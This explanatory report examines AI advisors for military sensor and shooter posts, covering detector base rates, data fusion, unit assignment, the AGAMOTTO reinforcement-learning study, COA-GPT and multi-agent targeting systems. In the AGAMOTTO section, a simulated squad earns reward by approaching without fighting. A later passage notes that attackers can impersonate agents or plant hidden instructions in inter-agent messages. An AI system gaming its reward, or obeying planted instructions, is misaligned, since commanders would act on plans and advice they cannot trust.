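# AI advisors for military commanders at the sensor and shooter levels

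## What an AI advisor at the sensor or shooter level is

A military AI advisor is software that recommends an assessment or an action to a person, who makes the decision. At the sensor and shooter levels, that person works close to the fighting, as a drone pilot, a radar operator, a member of a gun crew, or the commander directly above them. The advisor might suggest to a drone crew that a vehicle under the trees is probably a rocket launcher, or recommend to an artillery officer which of three batteries should fire on it. A more ambitious version would also warn them when a shot that makes tactical sense could have political effects, for instance by killing civilians on camera or drawing another state into the war.

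The sensor level consists of the people and equipment that detect, identify and track objects. The shooter level consists of those who carry out an engagement, such as an artillery battery or an aircraft crew. A small command post usually links the two, and any of these posts counts as a tactical node. They are connected by the targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain. Someone finds an object, establishes where and what it is, decides whether to attack it and with what, attacks, and then checks the result. A vignette in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College's press, shows how short this cycle can be. A Ukrainian soldier requests a strike on a ravine through DELTA, Ukraine's combat software, and the strike lands moments later, while analysts at headquarters are still working through the wider picture.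 The soldier didn't need the full data because the software had reduced it to what mattered at that post.

Commanders in the cycle choose among courses of action, which are possible plans, each with its own tasks, timing and risks. A course of action may fill a binder in a large headquarters, but in a gun battery it may be one sentence, such as "fire now from here" or "move first and fire in ten minutes".

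The sensor and shooter levels belong to the tactical level of war, the lowest of the three levels usually distinguished. At the strategic level, according to Small Wars Journal's (2025) summary of US joint doctrine, national leaders set a war's political objectives, form alliances and decide how to deter opponents. The operational level links those objectives to the battlefield through campaigns. The tactical level is about winning battles and engagements, and an older US Army course text, *Levels of War*, places corps (formations of tens of thousands of soldiers) and smaller units there. The U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), has since split the strategic level into a national and a theater level. *Aligning the Sustainment Warfighter Function with FM 3-0* (Simerly, 2022) attributes the split to the distinct work that an army headquarters does within one region of the world.

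Events move much faster at the tactical level, while strategic results may take years to appear (NDU Press, 2016). An advisor that gave strategic warnings to a gun battery would therefore have to connect a decision made in minutes with consequences that nobody can observe for months. Joint Publication 1, a basic text of US doctrine, also states that there are "no finite limits or boundaries between these levels". The blog post *Pick a Level, Any Level* quotes this line and goes further, arguing that the scheme describes nested operations well enough but that a war has a single outcome rather than three.

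### Detector, advisor, planning tool, weapon

People use "military AI" for at least four quite different things. Suppose that a drone camera passes over a truck parked beside a farmhouse.

A detector that labels an object in an image "truck, 87 percent" is an example of information automation, which collects, filters or interprets data without recommending an action. Some detectors are very narrow. Clearview AI, a US company, matches faces against a collection that it says holds 10 billion images, including 2 billion from Russian social media. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the company has offered its services to Ukraine and that the system's reliability remains unclear. A match gives a soldier at a checkpoint a name, which may be wrong, and no instruction on what to do with the person.

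Once a detector has found a truck, an advisor might suggest that the truck is probably carrying ammunition to the guns that fired that morning, that a mortar section can reach it, and that the crew should wait because there seems to be a family in the house. This is decision automation, which ranks options or recommends one. A designer can move from detection to advice without noticing. For example, a screen that lists forty detected vehicles in order of importance already gives advice, whatever the manufacturer calls it. Palantir's MetaConstellation falls somewhere between the two. By the company's description, which Wood and colleagues treat with some caution, it combines satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data, alerts users when conditions they have set are met, and answers questions in plain English about its recommendations. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software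 for combining battlefield data and managing targeting, also performs more than one of these functions.

A planning tool produces plans for a headquarters staff. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a staff to compare. A staff would not use it to assess a single truck. A staff also has more time than a drone crew and more people to find the flaws in a bad proposal.

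Detectors, advisors and planning tools are all decision-support systems, meaning software that gathers, analyses or ranks information for a decision-maker. Wood and colleagues date these systems to the 1970s, when programmers built them from elaborate decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Wood and colleagues explain what the software contributes using the "OODA loop", US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of decision-making as observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The software assembles a picture of the situation for the first two steps and can rank courses of action for the third, but leaves the acting to people.

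An autonomous weapon selects a truck and attacks it, while with an advisor, nothing happens to the truck until a person acts on the recommendation. The same recognition model can serve in both, so the difference lies in how the system is used more than in its code. If the person's act is removed, the advisor becomes the targeting component of an autonomous weapon. Wood and colleagues distinguish weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement from weapons with autonomy only in the "last mile", which take over the end of an attack when, for example, the link to the operator fails.

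Wood and colleagues insist on these distinctions because a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. The complaint that a machine decides over life and death applies directly to autonomous weapons. Critics of decision support worry instead that the way the software frames a choice may displace the user's own judgment. Detectors are the easiest to check, since the object either is a truck or is not, while recommendations are harder because they rest partly on guesses about people. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives "What will the enemy do?" as an example of a question whose uncertainty no system can fully remove, and adds that commanders struggle to get accurate data even on their own forces.

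### The Army War College's strategic advisor

The idea of a strategic advisor comes from headquarters far above the sensor and shooter levels. In October 2024 William Barry, a professor at the US Army War College, and Lieutenant Colonel Blair Wilcox described an "artificial-intelligence-enabled strategic advisor" in the college's online journal, War Room. Their article opens in the months before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, when six planners at US Army Europe and Africa had to work out where to place forces along NATO's eastern flank to reassure allies and deter an attack. The planners sometimes had little more than a map and their own experience, and much of what they produced was a best guess. Barry and Wilcox wanted future planners to be able to discuss such questions with software, including whether troops near an adversary's border would provoke escalation.

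They meant it for corps and theater army planners. The notes to *Hybrid Intelligence*, a podcast episode with both men, equate "corps through theater" with the strategic level. The older course text would classify a corps as tactical, so the use of "strategic" varies, but it does not include a gun battery.

Barry had developed the system over ten years. He and Wilcox call it a hybrid of machine learning, language processing and "cognitive computing". They distinguish it from commercial chatbots, which they say could not recommend harming people. They tried it in a wargame and in a classroom.

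The wargame was part of a course for commanders of land forces in joint and multinational operations. Twenty-three two-star generals had to allocate resources in a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. One student asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would need to drive from a port to its objective in a column with no more than 20 metres between vehicles. The advisor estimated about six hours and suggested several ways to ease the move, and a Marine officer then proposed a change to the plan. The only exchange Barry and Wilcox report from the game is this staff calculation. They give no example of advice about escalation and do not say whether anyone checked the six-hour estimate.

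For the classroom trial, Barry trained the advisor on the readings for eleven lessons and joined a War College seminar. At first he hid the advisor behind a laptop screen, consulted it and answered in his own voice. Some students called the help unfair. In the third lesson the class demanded to see it, and for the remaining twenty-seven hours it had its own monitor beside him. In the sixth lesson the instructor asked it for the three main points of the day, which it produced after about five seconds. While copying them onto the whiteboard, the instructor noticed that two principles were missing and one needed clarifying. Barry and Wilcox count this as a success because the gaps led the class to a better understanding. The instructor agreed that the advisor was useful "even when it's wrong on a point or two". That standard suits a seminar, which has time to discuss missing points, but a gun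 crew does not have that time.

The trial provides only thin evidence. The account comes from the people who built and promoted the system. They describe no control group that did the same work without it, and they report no scores for anyone's plans. The Apache pilot who arrived sceptical and left persuaded shows that the advisor could win people over, but validating a system requires proof that it does what its users need under the conditions in which they will use it.

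Wilcox himself soon sounded more cautious. He and Barry argued in 2025, in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, that generative AI cannot make command decisions, because it infers from past observations while a commander must decide in the face of the unknown. That argument rests on how the models work and is open to doubt. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, give more concrete evidence from wargames. In July 2025 a War College team had access to Donovan, a system from the company Scale AI that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had at first discouraged its use, and as soon as they allowed it, the team asked it for a solution. The plan it produced looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play they saw the flaw, but one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said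 it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. In an exercise earlier that month, about a Chinese cyber-attack, the scenario did not mention Taiwan and neither did the students or Donovan's answers, although a strategic advisor would be there to catch such an omission.

Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and Donovan was a different product from Barry's. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, also found Donovan weak at computation and at reasoning about geography, both of which the six-hour answer required. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and later models calculate far better, so that weakness may not last. Better models would not necessarily reduce the team member's deference, because people have more reason to stop checking a model that is right more often.

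Psychologists call what happened to that team automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, by acting on its errors or by missing what it fails to flag. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output when its record warrants using it. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the advisor is in the case at hand. If an advisor were right about vehicles 95% of the time in open desert but only 60% of the time in a town, a crew with calibrated trust would usually follow it in the desert and look again in the town.

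### The strategic corporal

The case for moving strategic advice down to a drone crew or a gun battery rests on an older idea. In *The Strategic Corporal*, Charles Krulak (1999), then head of the US Marine Corps, told the story of Corporal Hernandez, a fictional squad leader at a checkpoint in the capital of a famine-stricken African country. His morning is routine until, within about half an hour, a crowd throws rocks, someone shoots down a relief helicopter nearby, and militiamen with automatic weapons drive up to the barricade with a television crew behind them. The rules of engagement treat anyone with an automatic weapon as hostile, so Hernandez is allowed to open fire.

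He does not. He considers that reinforcements are minutes away, that the crash site lies in a neighbouring force's sector, and that shooting would probably kill civilians and endanger the relief mission. He also considers that he does not know what the militia leaders intend or whether his squad could reach the wreck. Then he radios the liaison officer with the neighbouring force, learns that medics are already on their way, and reports that a rival militia is heading for the same place. Reinforcements arrive with a local mediator, the gunmen withdraw and the crowd calms down.

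Krulak drew the lesson that a junior leader acting far from senior supervision and in view of the media can affect the operational and strategic levels as well as the immediate fight. Most missions look more like that checkpoint than like a tank battle. The U.S. Army says the overwhelming majority of its operations take place below the threshold of armed conflict or in limited contingencies. An advisor could in principle have supplied much of the information Hernandez needed, such as what the neighbouring force knew and what consequences a shot would have beyond the street. A detector alone would have served him badly, because it would have correctly flagged the automatic weapons, and under the rules of engagement their presence was enough to justify firing.

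Krulak's remedy, which involved no machines, was to recruit Marines of character, educate them throughout their careers and mentor them. He also wanted corporals to have more authority and less micromanagement, which is close to mission command, in which superiors state the intent and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Software that gives a corporal political warnings might strengthen his judgment, or it might let generals interfere in his decisions. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) discusses this danger under the name "tactical generals".

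The Modern War Institute's *Krulak Revisited* blames later readers for turning the strategic corporal into a "toxic" myth, and Feltey's *Debunking the Myth of the Strategic Corporal* attacks the idea itself. The design of an advisor depends a good deal on how often a corporal's act changes a war. If such cases are very rare, a crew would see many strategic warnings for each one that mattered, and would probably learn to ignore them.

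An AI strategic advisor at the sensor or shooter level is still a proposal, with no settled definition in doctrine. The War College built its advisor for planners several echelons higher, and Krulak was writing about training Marines. Anyone specifying such a system must first decide which posts it serves, which consequences it should warn about, and whose political judgment the warnings reflect.

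## What the advisor does at each post and how it forms its advice

After choosing which posts an advisor will serve, a designer has to decide how much of the work at each post the software should do. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a widely used way of describing this. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Automation can support each stage to a different degree. In the case of the truck beside the farmhouse, software that turns the drone's camera towards vehicles supports acquisition, and software that works out that the truck is probably carrying ammunition supports analysis. Software that recommends waiting until the family has left the house supports the choice. If an officer decides to fire and the software then sends the order to the mortar section, it supports the action.

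Information automation covers the acquiring and analysing stages, and decision automation covers the choosing stage. An advisor can also do clerical work at the acting stage. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how the Maven Smart System passes target information and fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved them. This avoids retyping the coordinates, which was slow and caused errors. But retyping also made a second person read the order, so a designer who removes it may want to add another check.

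The advisor's display should depend on who is using it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that an air defender would see airborne objects that might be a threat and the units free to intercept them, while a corps fires officer would see likely threats in order of priority and the units best able to engage them. Similarly, a drone crew mostly needs help acquiring and analysing information, a gun battery needs to know who could respond and any reasons not to, and the command post has to compare whole courses of action.

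An error at one post spreads to the others. If the drone crew's advisor mistakes a grain lorry for a rocket launcher, the battery's advisor may match the lorry to a suitable gun, and the command post may base an otherwise sound plan on a launcher that isn't there.

### Identifying objects at the sensor

Most detectors are classifiers. Developers collect thousands of images in which people have labelled the objects, and adjust a neural network until its answers match the labels. The trained network gives each new object a score for every category, and the advisor raises an alert when the score for "military" passes a threshold.

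The score can look like a probability without being a reliable one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers sometimes give a wrong answer with high confidence, and that operators generally have no tool for identifying which outputs are more likely to be wrong. A classifier trained on tanks in a European winter may fail in a desert.

Even a detector known to be highly accurate will mislead a crew if the objects it looks for are rare. Suppose drones photograph 10,000 objects in a district, of which 100 are military and 9,900 are civilian. The detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It correctly flags 95 of the military objects, but it also flags 495 of the civilian ones. Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or about 16%, are correct. A crew that knows only that the detector is "95% accurate" will probably expect 95% of its alerts to be correct.

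Statisticians call the 1% the base rate, and it affects the result as much as the detector does. In an assembly area behind the enemy's front line, where perhaps 20% of the objects are military, about 83% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. An advisor must therefore consider where the drone is flying as well as what its camera shows. Raising the threshold also makes alerts more reliable, but the detector then misses more military objects. If a stricter setting flagged only 1% of the civilian objects but found only 80% of the military ones, 80 of 179 alerts, or about 45%, would be correct, and the detector would miss 20 military objects instead of five.

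A second sensor helps much more, as long as its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If a radar of the same quality looks at all 590 flagged objects, it confirms about 90 of the 95 correct alerts and about 25 of the 495 false ones. About 90 of the 115 objects flagged by both sensors are then military, or 78%.

The calculation is simpler in odds. Before any report, the odds that an object is military are 1 to 99. An alert multiplies them by 19, because a military object is 19 times as likely as a civilian one to cause an alert (95% versus 5%). One alert gives odds of 19 to 99, and two independent alerts give 361 to 99. If the camera gives an alert but the radar does not, the radar's report divides the odds by 19, returning them to 1 to 99, a probability of 1%.

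Now suppose the second report comes from the same drone image. An analyst has seen the camera's alert and typed "military truck" into a chat channel, and the advisor reads both the alert and the message. The analyst would have sent the message whether the alert was right or wrong, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 16%. Software that makes the mistake of double counting, by treating the message as an independent report, will show 78%.

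Many real pairs of sensors are only partly independent. Two cameras may both mistake a water tank on a trailer for a missile because it looks the same to both. If the second camera repeats the first camera's classification for half of the objects and classifies the rest independently, agreement between them raises the probability that the identification is correct from 16% to only about 26%.

A system that draws on many sources can easily count the same sighting more than once. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list sensor reports, imagery, briefings, military chat and social media among the possible inputs, and a single sighting could appear in all of them. Some vendors claim to address double counting. ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a product that compares sources, weighs their confidence and marks uncertainty. According to its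 maker, planners used it in a US special operations exercise to analyze satellite images, signals, maritime data and news. Comparing sources helps only if the software can tell when three news items come from the same post.

Data fusion, the combining of reports about the same thing, can go wrong at several steps. The software first puts the reports on a common clock and map. It then has to work out which reports refer to the same object, and if two trucks are parked close together, it may mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. It can update the odds only after that step. To avoid double counting, it must record each report's origin and count each origin once. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces that would show the operator this kind of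 record as a chain of evidence behind every threat estimate. An operator who can open the chain may notice that the same photograph appears in it twice.

An advisor can also obtain the second report itself. *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, an article for Donovan's maker, Scale AI (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), describes "cross-cueing", in which an alert from a weak sensor immediately sends a better sensor to look. In the example above, the better sensor would have to examine 590 objects instead of 10,000. It would not find the five military objects that the first sensor missed, because no alert would send it to them.

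"Military truck, 95%" would therefore be a poor message to send to the crew. "Possible military truck, seen by one camera two minutes ago, not checked by radar" is longer, but it gives them what they need to decide whether to look again.

### Matching units to requests at the shooter

The advisor at a gun battery or an aircraft crew's post starts with a list of units that might respond. It removes any unit that is too far away, has no suitable munitions left, or would endanger friendly troops. It then ranks the rest, for example by how soon each unit could respond and what other task it would have to drop.

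Choosing which unit to send becomes hard when several requests arrive together. Suppose two patrols ask for support. Unit A could help the northern patrol in 4 minutes or the southern one in 5. Unit B would need 6 minutes for the north and 20 for the south. If the officer handles the northern request first and sends the fastest unit, A goes north and the southern patrol waits 20 minutes for B. Sending B north and A south gets help to both within 6 minutes. Mathematicians call this an assignment problem, and standard methods solve it quickly even when there are too many units for an officer to compare by eye.

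Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see the same kind of problem in planning an air campaign, where staff must match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers. The full planning cycle takes 72 hours, and a late change to one mission can upset many others. They compare the task to parcel delivery and estimate that algorithms could cut the allocation step from 12–18 hours to a few hours, most of it human review, though no such system exists yet. The comparison makes the task look somewhat easier than it is, because targets, unlike delivery addresses, can move or hide. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also doubt that software can reliably choose the right weapon for a given effect, and would have it collect the facts for experienced people.

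The advisor's matches depend on accurate lists. Army units regularly report their ammunition and fuel, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. An advisor that relies on them could recommend a battery that has run out of ammunition. The crew will notice that error, but they are less likely to notice an out-of-date no-strike list, which names the places that forces must not attack. When poor communications or classification rules prevent staffs from working on one shared copy, each staff edits its own. One staff may move a building from the target list to the no-strike list after learning that it shelters civilians, while another post keeps using the old version.

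The designer also has to decide how the software treats civilians. One option is to lower a target's rank when civilians are present, as the software would for a delay. It would then recommend a sufficiently important target however many civilians were there, and whoever set the weights would have made a legal and moral decision that the commander might never see. The software can avoid this by stopping the recommendation when civilians are present and referring the case to a person. This still fails if the software treats missing information as evidence that there are no civilians, because "no civilians reported" can mean that a drone watched the house for an hour or that nobody looked.

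The advisor should mark each constraint as met, broken or unknown. For the truck beside the farmhouse, it might tell the officer that the mortar section can respond in three minutes, that no friendly troops are known to be nearby, and that nobody has checked the house since morning. The last item might lead the officer to ask the drone crew for another pass before doing anything else.

### Planning by rules

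At the command post, the options are whole plans. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, a South Korean proposal by Park, Shim and Kim (2026), divides planning into analysing the mission, developing courses of action, testing them by wargame or simulation, and choosing one. Before these steps, a staff must estimate what the enemy will do, and Park and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate can spoil every plan built on it.

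The oldest planning programs apply rules written by experts. For example, if the enemy holds a bridge and there is a ford within a kilometre, a rule might require the program to include the ford as an option. An officer who doubts the result can look up the rule and see which fact triggered it. However, nobody can write a rule for every situation. An end-to-end model, by contrast, turns raw data into a result without any human-designed steps in between. Park and colleagues note that this makes the result hard to explain, which is a problem for a commander who may have to justify it. They propose combining rules with learned models.

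### AGAMOTTO

A program can also look for a plan by testing many in a simulated fight. AGAMOTTO, a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, does this for the leaders of companies and smaller units, which puts it closer to the sensor and shooter levels than most planning tools. These leaders must turn an order from above into their own plan, sometimes within a few hours and with little help (Corbett, 2026, *AGAMOTTO*).

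The leader works on the Tactical Assault Kit, a map and planning application that US forces already use widely. AGAMOTTO takes the units' positions, the planned route and the objective from the map, sends them in a standard military message format to a combat simulator called RIDE, and returns the result to the map. AGAMOTTO can play through the leader's own plan, in simulation mode, or try to generate a better one.

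The simulation mode worked in early tests, in which a simulated squad followed a route the researcher drew on the map. A leader could use this to estimate how long a move will take and at what range fighting may start. But the simulated soldiers cannot take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead, fly a drone or call for artillery, so a leader has more reason to trust the march times than the casualty figures.

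To generate plans, AGAMOTTO uses reinforcement learning, in which software begins with more or less random actions and gradually favours those that earn points. At each step *t* the program receives a description of the situation, takes an action and gets a reward *r*. Training searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected value of

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

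The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Corbett set it at 0.99. The description of the situation contained only the coordinates of the squad and its objective.

The test took place in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. Two squads of about ten soldiers each faced each other, without vehicles, artillery or aircraft. The friendly squad's task was "attack to destroy". It earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and lost 5 if it was destroyed. It gained 0.45 points for each enemy soldier killed and lost 0.50 for each of its own killed. It also earned 0.002 points for every decision that took it closer to the enemy, lost 0.0008 for every one that took it farther away, and lost 0.002 for bumping into an obstacle. A run ended without a bonus after 5,000 steps. The rewards did not take civilians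 into account.

Corbett required an answer within six hours, roughly how long a small unit has to plan. The test used a gaming computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, which a unit could plausibly have with it. The simulator ran at fifty times normal speed. Early attempts took more than eight hours. Corbett then compared a baseline with four versions that each changed one setting.

| Version | Average reward, last half of runs | Training time (minutes) | Enemy kills per run | Friendly losses per run |
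|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 209 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shorter time horizon | 8.66 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual kills and losses | 2.04 | 211 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

All five versions finished in time, but none produced a squad that could do its job. The three with the highest rewards killed nobody. A leader who looked only at rewards would have picked the version with the shorter time horizon, whose squad earned 8.66 without harming the enemy it was supposed to destroy.

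Corbett's explanation is that training settled too early on a locally optimal policy, one that beats similar policies but not very different ones that training never tried. The squad may have learned to approach the enemy rather than fight because of the reward values. A squad that came a little closer at each of 5,000 steps would earn 10 points, while destroying an enemy squad of ten without loss earns 9.5. The discount further reduces the incentive to win, because at a γ of 0.99, 5 points earned 500 decisions from now count for about 0.03 points. This account of the rewards is an inference from the published numbers, and another run with a smaller reward for approaching could test it. The only version that killed anyone gave no points for individual kills. Its score isn't directly comparable with the others because it had fewer ways to earn points.

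Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning of this kind will probably not be enough by itself, and wants to start from the leader's own plan instead of random movements. Two methods might do this, but neither has been tested in AGAMOTTO yet. In generative adversarial imitation learning, one network produces movements and a second learns to distinguish them from the leader's, until the second network no longer can. The software learns to copy the leader without directly using the mission rewards. Advantage-weighted actor-critic also learns from the leader's example but weights each action by exp(A/λ), where A estimates how much better the action is than the policy's usual result and λ sets how strongly that difference counts. Good moves from the leader's plan then influence the result more than bad ones, and the software can still improve on the plan.

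Starting from the leader's plan should save time but could make the advice less useful. A program that imitates the leader will tend to return a neater version of the same plan, including any basic mistake. Corbett prefers advantage-weighted learning, which is less prone to this.

Nobody knows whether AGAMOTTO saves leaders time or effort, because the study with human users has not yet taken place. A forecast of enemy action should show a range of outcomes, but Corbett notes that the Army's command systems have no effective way to display one.

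### Language models and teams of agents

A language model needs no new training for each village, because its developers have already trained it on a huge amount of text. *COA-GPT*, from the US Army's research laboratory, was an early attempt to use one for military planning. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from doctrine, a description of the mission and terrain, and a list of every unit with its coordinates. The model had to command each friendly unit either to move to a point and fight whatever was on the way or to engage a particular enemy unit. It produced plans within seconds, and a user could ask for changes in ordinary English.

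COA-GPT's plans were tested in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and defeat 17 enemy units. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat or friendly unit lost. Each version of the system produced five plans, and each plan was run ten times. With text input alone, COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier reinforcement-learning programs, the best of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. After two rounds of human feedback, its best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score.

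The feedback was the same each time and included a good deal of tactical advice, such as an instruction to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, so part of the improvement is due to the person who wrote it. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave one order at the start, while the expert and the other programs could react throughout the battle. The enemy was easy to plan against because its ground units defended fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

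Gallitelli objects to the scoring itself. It assumes that the planner knows the position of every unit and that every action has a clear effect, and it leaves out civilians, morale and the long-term consequences of a fight. It also gives friendly and enemy losses equal and opposite weight, so a plan that destroys six enemy units and loses five friendly ones gets the same combat score as a plan that destroys one and loses none. Gallitelli compares this to the US use of body counts in Vietnam. He does see an advantage in speed and variety, because a program can offer dozens of courses of action where a staff usually manages two or three. But a small command post would need some way to compare dozens of plans, and using this score would lead to the same problem. A newer model than GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, might write better plans, but the score would still have the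 same flaws.

More recent designs divide the work among several software agents. An agent is typically a language model that repeatedly plans a step, uses a tool such as a database or a simulator, and reads the result. In the architecture that Braga and colleagues propose, a coordinating agent breaks a request into parts and passes them to specialised agents, each of which can access only the data and tools it needs. At the tactical level, the agents could receive live sensor data but only raise alerts and make suggestions. Any recommendation that might affect a weapon system would have to pass through a "human-approval gate". The design is conceptual and has no prototype.

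*IFPV* (2026) describes a system that has run in simulation. Agents called Pathfinder, Analyst, Planner and Validator turn a commander's intent into sequences of actions for several platforms, and a simulated opponent then tests the plan. The system raised mission success by 19.4% and cut average operational cost by 41.7% compared with a language model that wrote its plan in a single step. These results support splitting up the work and testing the plan, at least in that simulation, but they do not include a comparison with a human staff.

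Splitting the work among agents also creates new ways to fail. If four agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and nobody catches the errors, the chain is correct only about 81% of the time. A validating agent is supposed to catch these errors, but if it runs on the same language model as the planning agent, it may have the same blind spots, and its approval then adds little assurance. Braga and colleagues add that agents become less reliable over long tasks, and that attackers can impersonate one agent to another or hide instructions in the material agents exchange. In some systems without adequate safeguards, such attacks succeeded every time.

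The US military has nevertheless moved quickly towards agents. In June 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network to support battle management and targeting. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (2026), the system's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The system builds on work by Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* (2026) reports that its first uses will include "predictive targeting".

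The department says in its announcement that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. In terms of the four stages, the software acquires and analyses information and prepares the choice. It still has considerable influence, because a commander who sees three options cannot easily tell what the agents left out. The department promises rigorous testing but gives no results, and "within seconds" refers only to producing the options, not checking them. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The project's partners are the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, so for now it serves headquarters far above a gun battery.

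### Lost links and small computers

Jamming, hills or a damaged antenna can cut a tactical node off from the data behind its advice. In the worked example, an object that both the camera and the radar have flagged is military 78% of the time. If the radar link fails, the crew has only the camera's alerts for new objects, and 84% of those are false. The screen may look much the same as before, so the advisor has to show which sources are missing and lower its estimates accordingly.

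Information that arrived before the failure also goes out of date. A truck that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour may be up to 10 kilometres from where a drone saw it twenty minutes ago. The advisor can draw a growing circle around the last known position and withdraw its recommendation once the circle becomes too large to be useful. It should also stop relying on old reports that a place is empty, since a house that was empty at noon may be full by one o'clock. When the link returns, delayed messages arrive all at once, and the software may count old sightings as fresh confirmation unless each message carries its original time and source.

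A weak connection can be harder to notice than a lost one. The sender may compress images to save bandwidth, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a classifier trained on sharp images may perform badly on poor ones. If the detector's accuracy dropped from 95% to 85% on both kinds of object, it would raise 85 correct alerts and 1,485 false ones, so only about 5% of its alerts would be correct. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the software to choose what to send first when bandwidth is short. For a battery, changes to the no-strike list and the positions of friendly troops should come before almost anything else.

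The advisor depends less on the link if its software runs at the post. COA-GPT used a model on OpenAI's servers, so a post without a connection could not have used it. Braga and colleagues suggest open models such as Llama and Mistral, which armed forces can run on their own machines. A computer that fits in a vehicle can usually run only the smaller models, which tend to make more mistakes on complicated plans.

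The methods need very different amounts of computing. Checking constraints and matching a handful of units to requests takes very little, and a trained detector can run on modest hardware. AGAMOTTO needs far more because it retrains for each combination of terrain, enemy and task. Its baseline took almost four hours on a powerful gaming computer for a fight between two squads, and a weaker machine would either exceed the six-hour limit or have to stop training early. If the enemy turned out to be in the next village, the leader would have to restart the training or go ahead without it. For a gun battery, it makes sense to run the constraint checks and the matching locally, and to request generated plans from elsewhere while there is a connection.

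## Asking the advisor about political and strategic consequences

Suppose the truck is three kilometres from the border of a neighbouring country that has stayed out of the war. A battery can reach the truck, no friendly troops are nearby, and a drone has watched long enough to show that civilians are probably not there. An ordinary advisor would recommend firing, but a strategic advisor would also have to help the officer judge whether the strike could bring the neighbour into the war.

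High confidence about the target doesn't settle what the political and strategic consequences of shooting would be. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with an invented crisis in which software called ARGUS reports a swarm of attack drones over the Baltic states, gives a confidence of 98.7% and recommends shooting. Jamming has cut off the troops who could look for themselves. The officer on duty suspects that someone sent the drones to bait NATO into firing first. ARGUS also reports "hostile intent confirmed" based on the drones' path and electronic emissions, although nobody can tell from either what the sender hopes to provoke.

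### What the officer would need to know

The question about the neighbour breaks down into several smaller ones, and different people hold the knowledge that each one needs.

| Question about the truck | Knowledge needed | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Could a shell or fragments land across the border? | The truck's position, the accuracy of the guns, a current map | The battery |
| Is anyone from the neighbouring country with the truck? | Intelligence on units and foreign advisers in the area | Intelligence staff, often only in part |
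| Would destroying it serve the commander's intent? | The purpose behind the current orders | The command post |
| Do political limits allow it today? | Rules of engagement, recent instructions, diplomatic talks | Higher headquarters and the government |
| How would the neighbour read the strike, and what would it do? | The beliefs and plans of foreign leaders | Those leaders, if they have decided |

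Software can calculate the first answer. The political limits are harder, because they can change between written orders and governments keep some of them secret. If diplomats are negotiating with the neighbour this week, a gun battery probably shouldn't store that fact on a computer the enemy could capture, but an advisor without it would treat the strike as routine.

How the neighbour interprets the strike depends partly on what it can see. Its radar might pick up shells flying towards the border without showing the truck they are aimed at. Its leaders might take the strike for an accident, a warning or the start of an offensive, and they may not know how they would respond until it happens.

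### Fixed warnings and predictions

An advisor could handle the border with a fixed warning or a prediction. A fixed warning applies a rule that people wrote in advance, such as "any target within five kilometres of the border needs approval from brigade". A prediction estimates what somebody will do, for example "a strike here carries a 10% risk that the neighbour will send troops".

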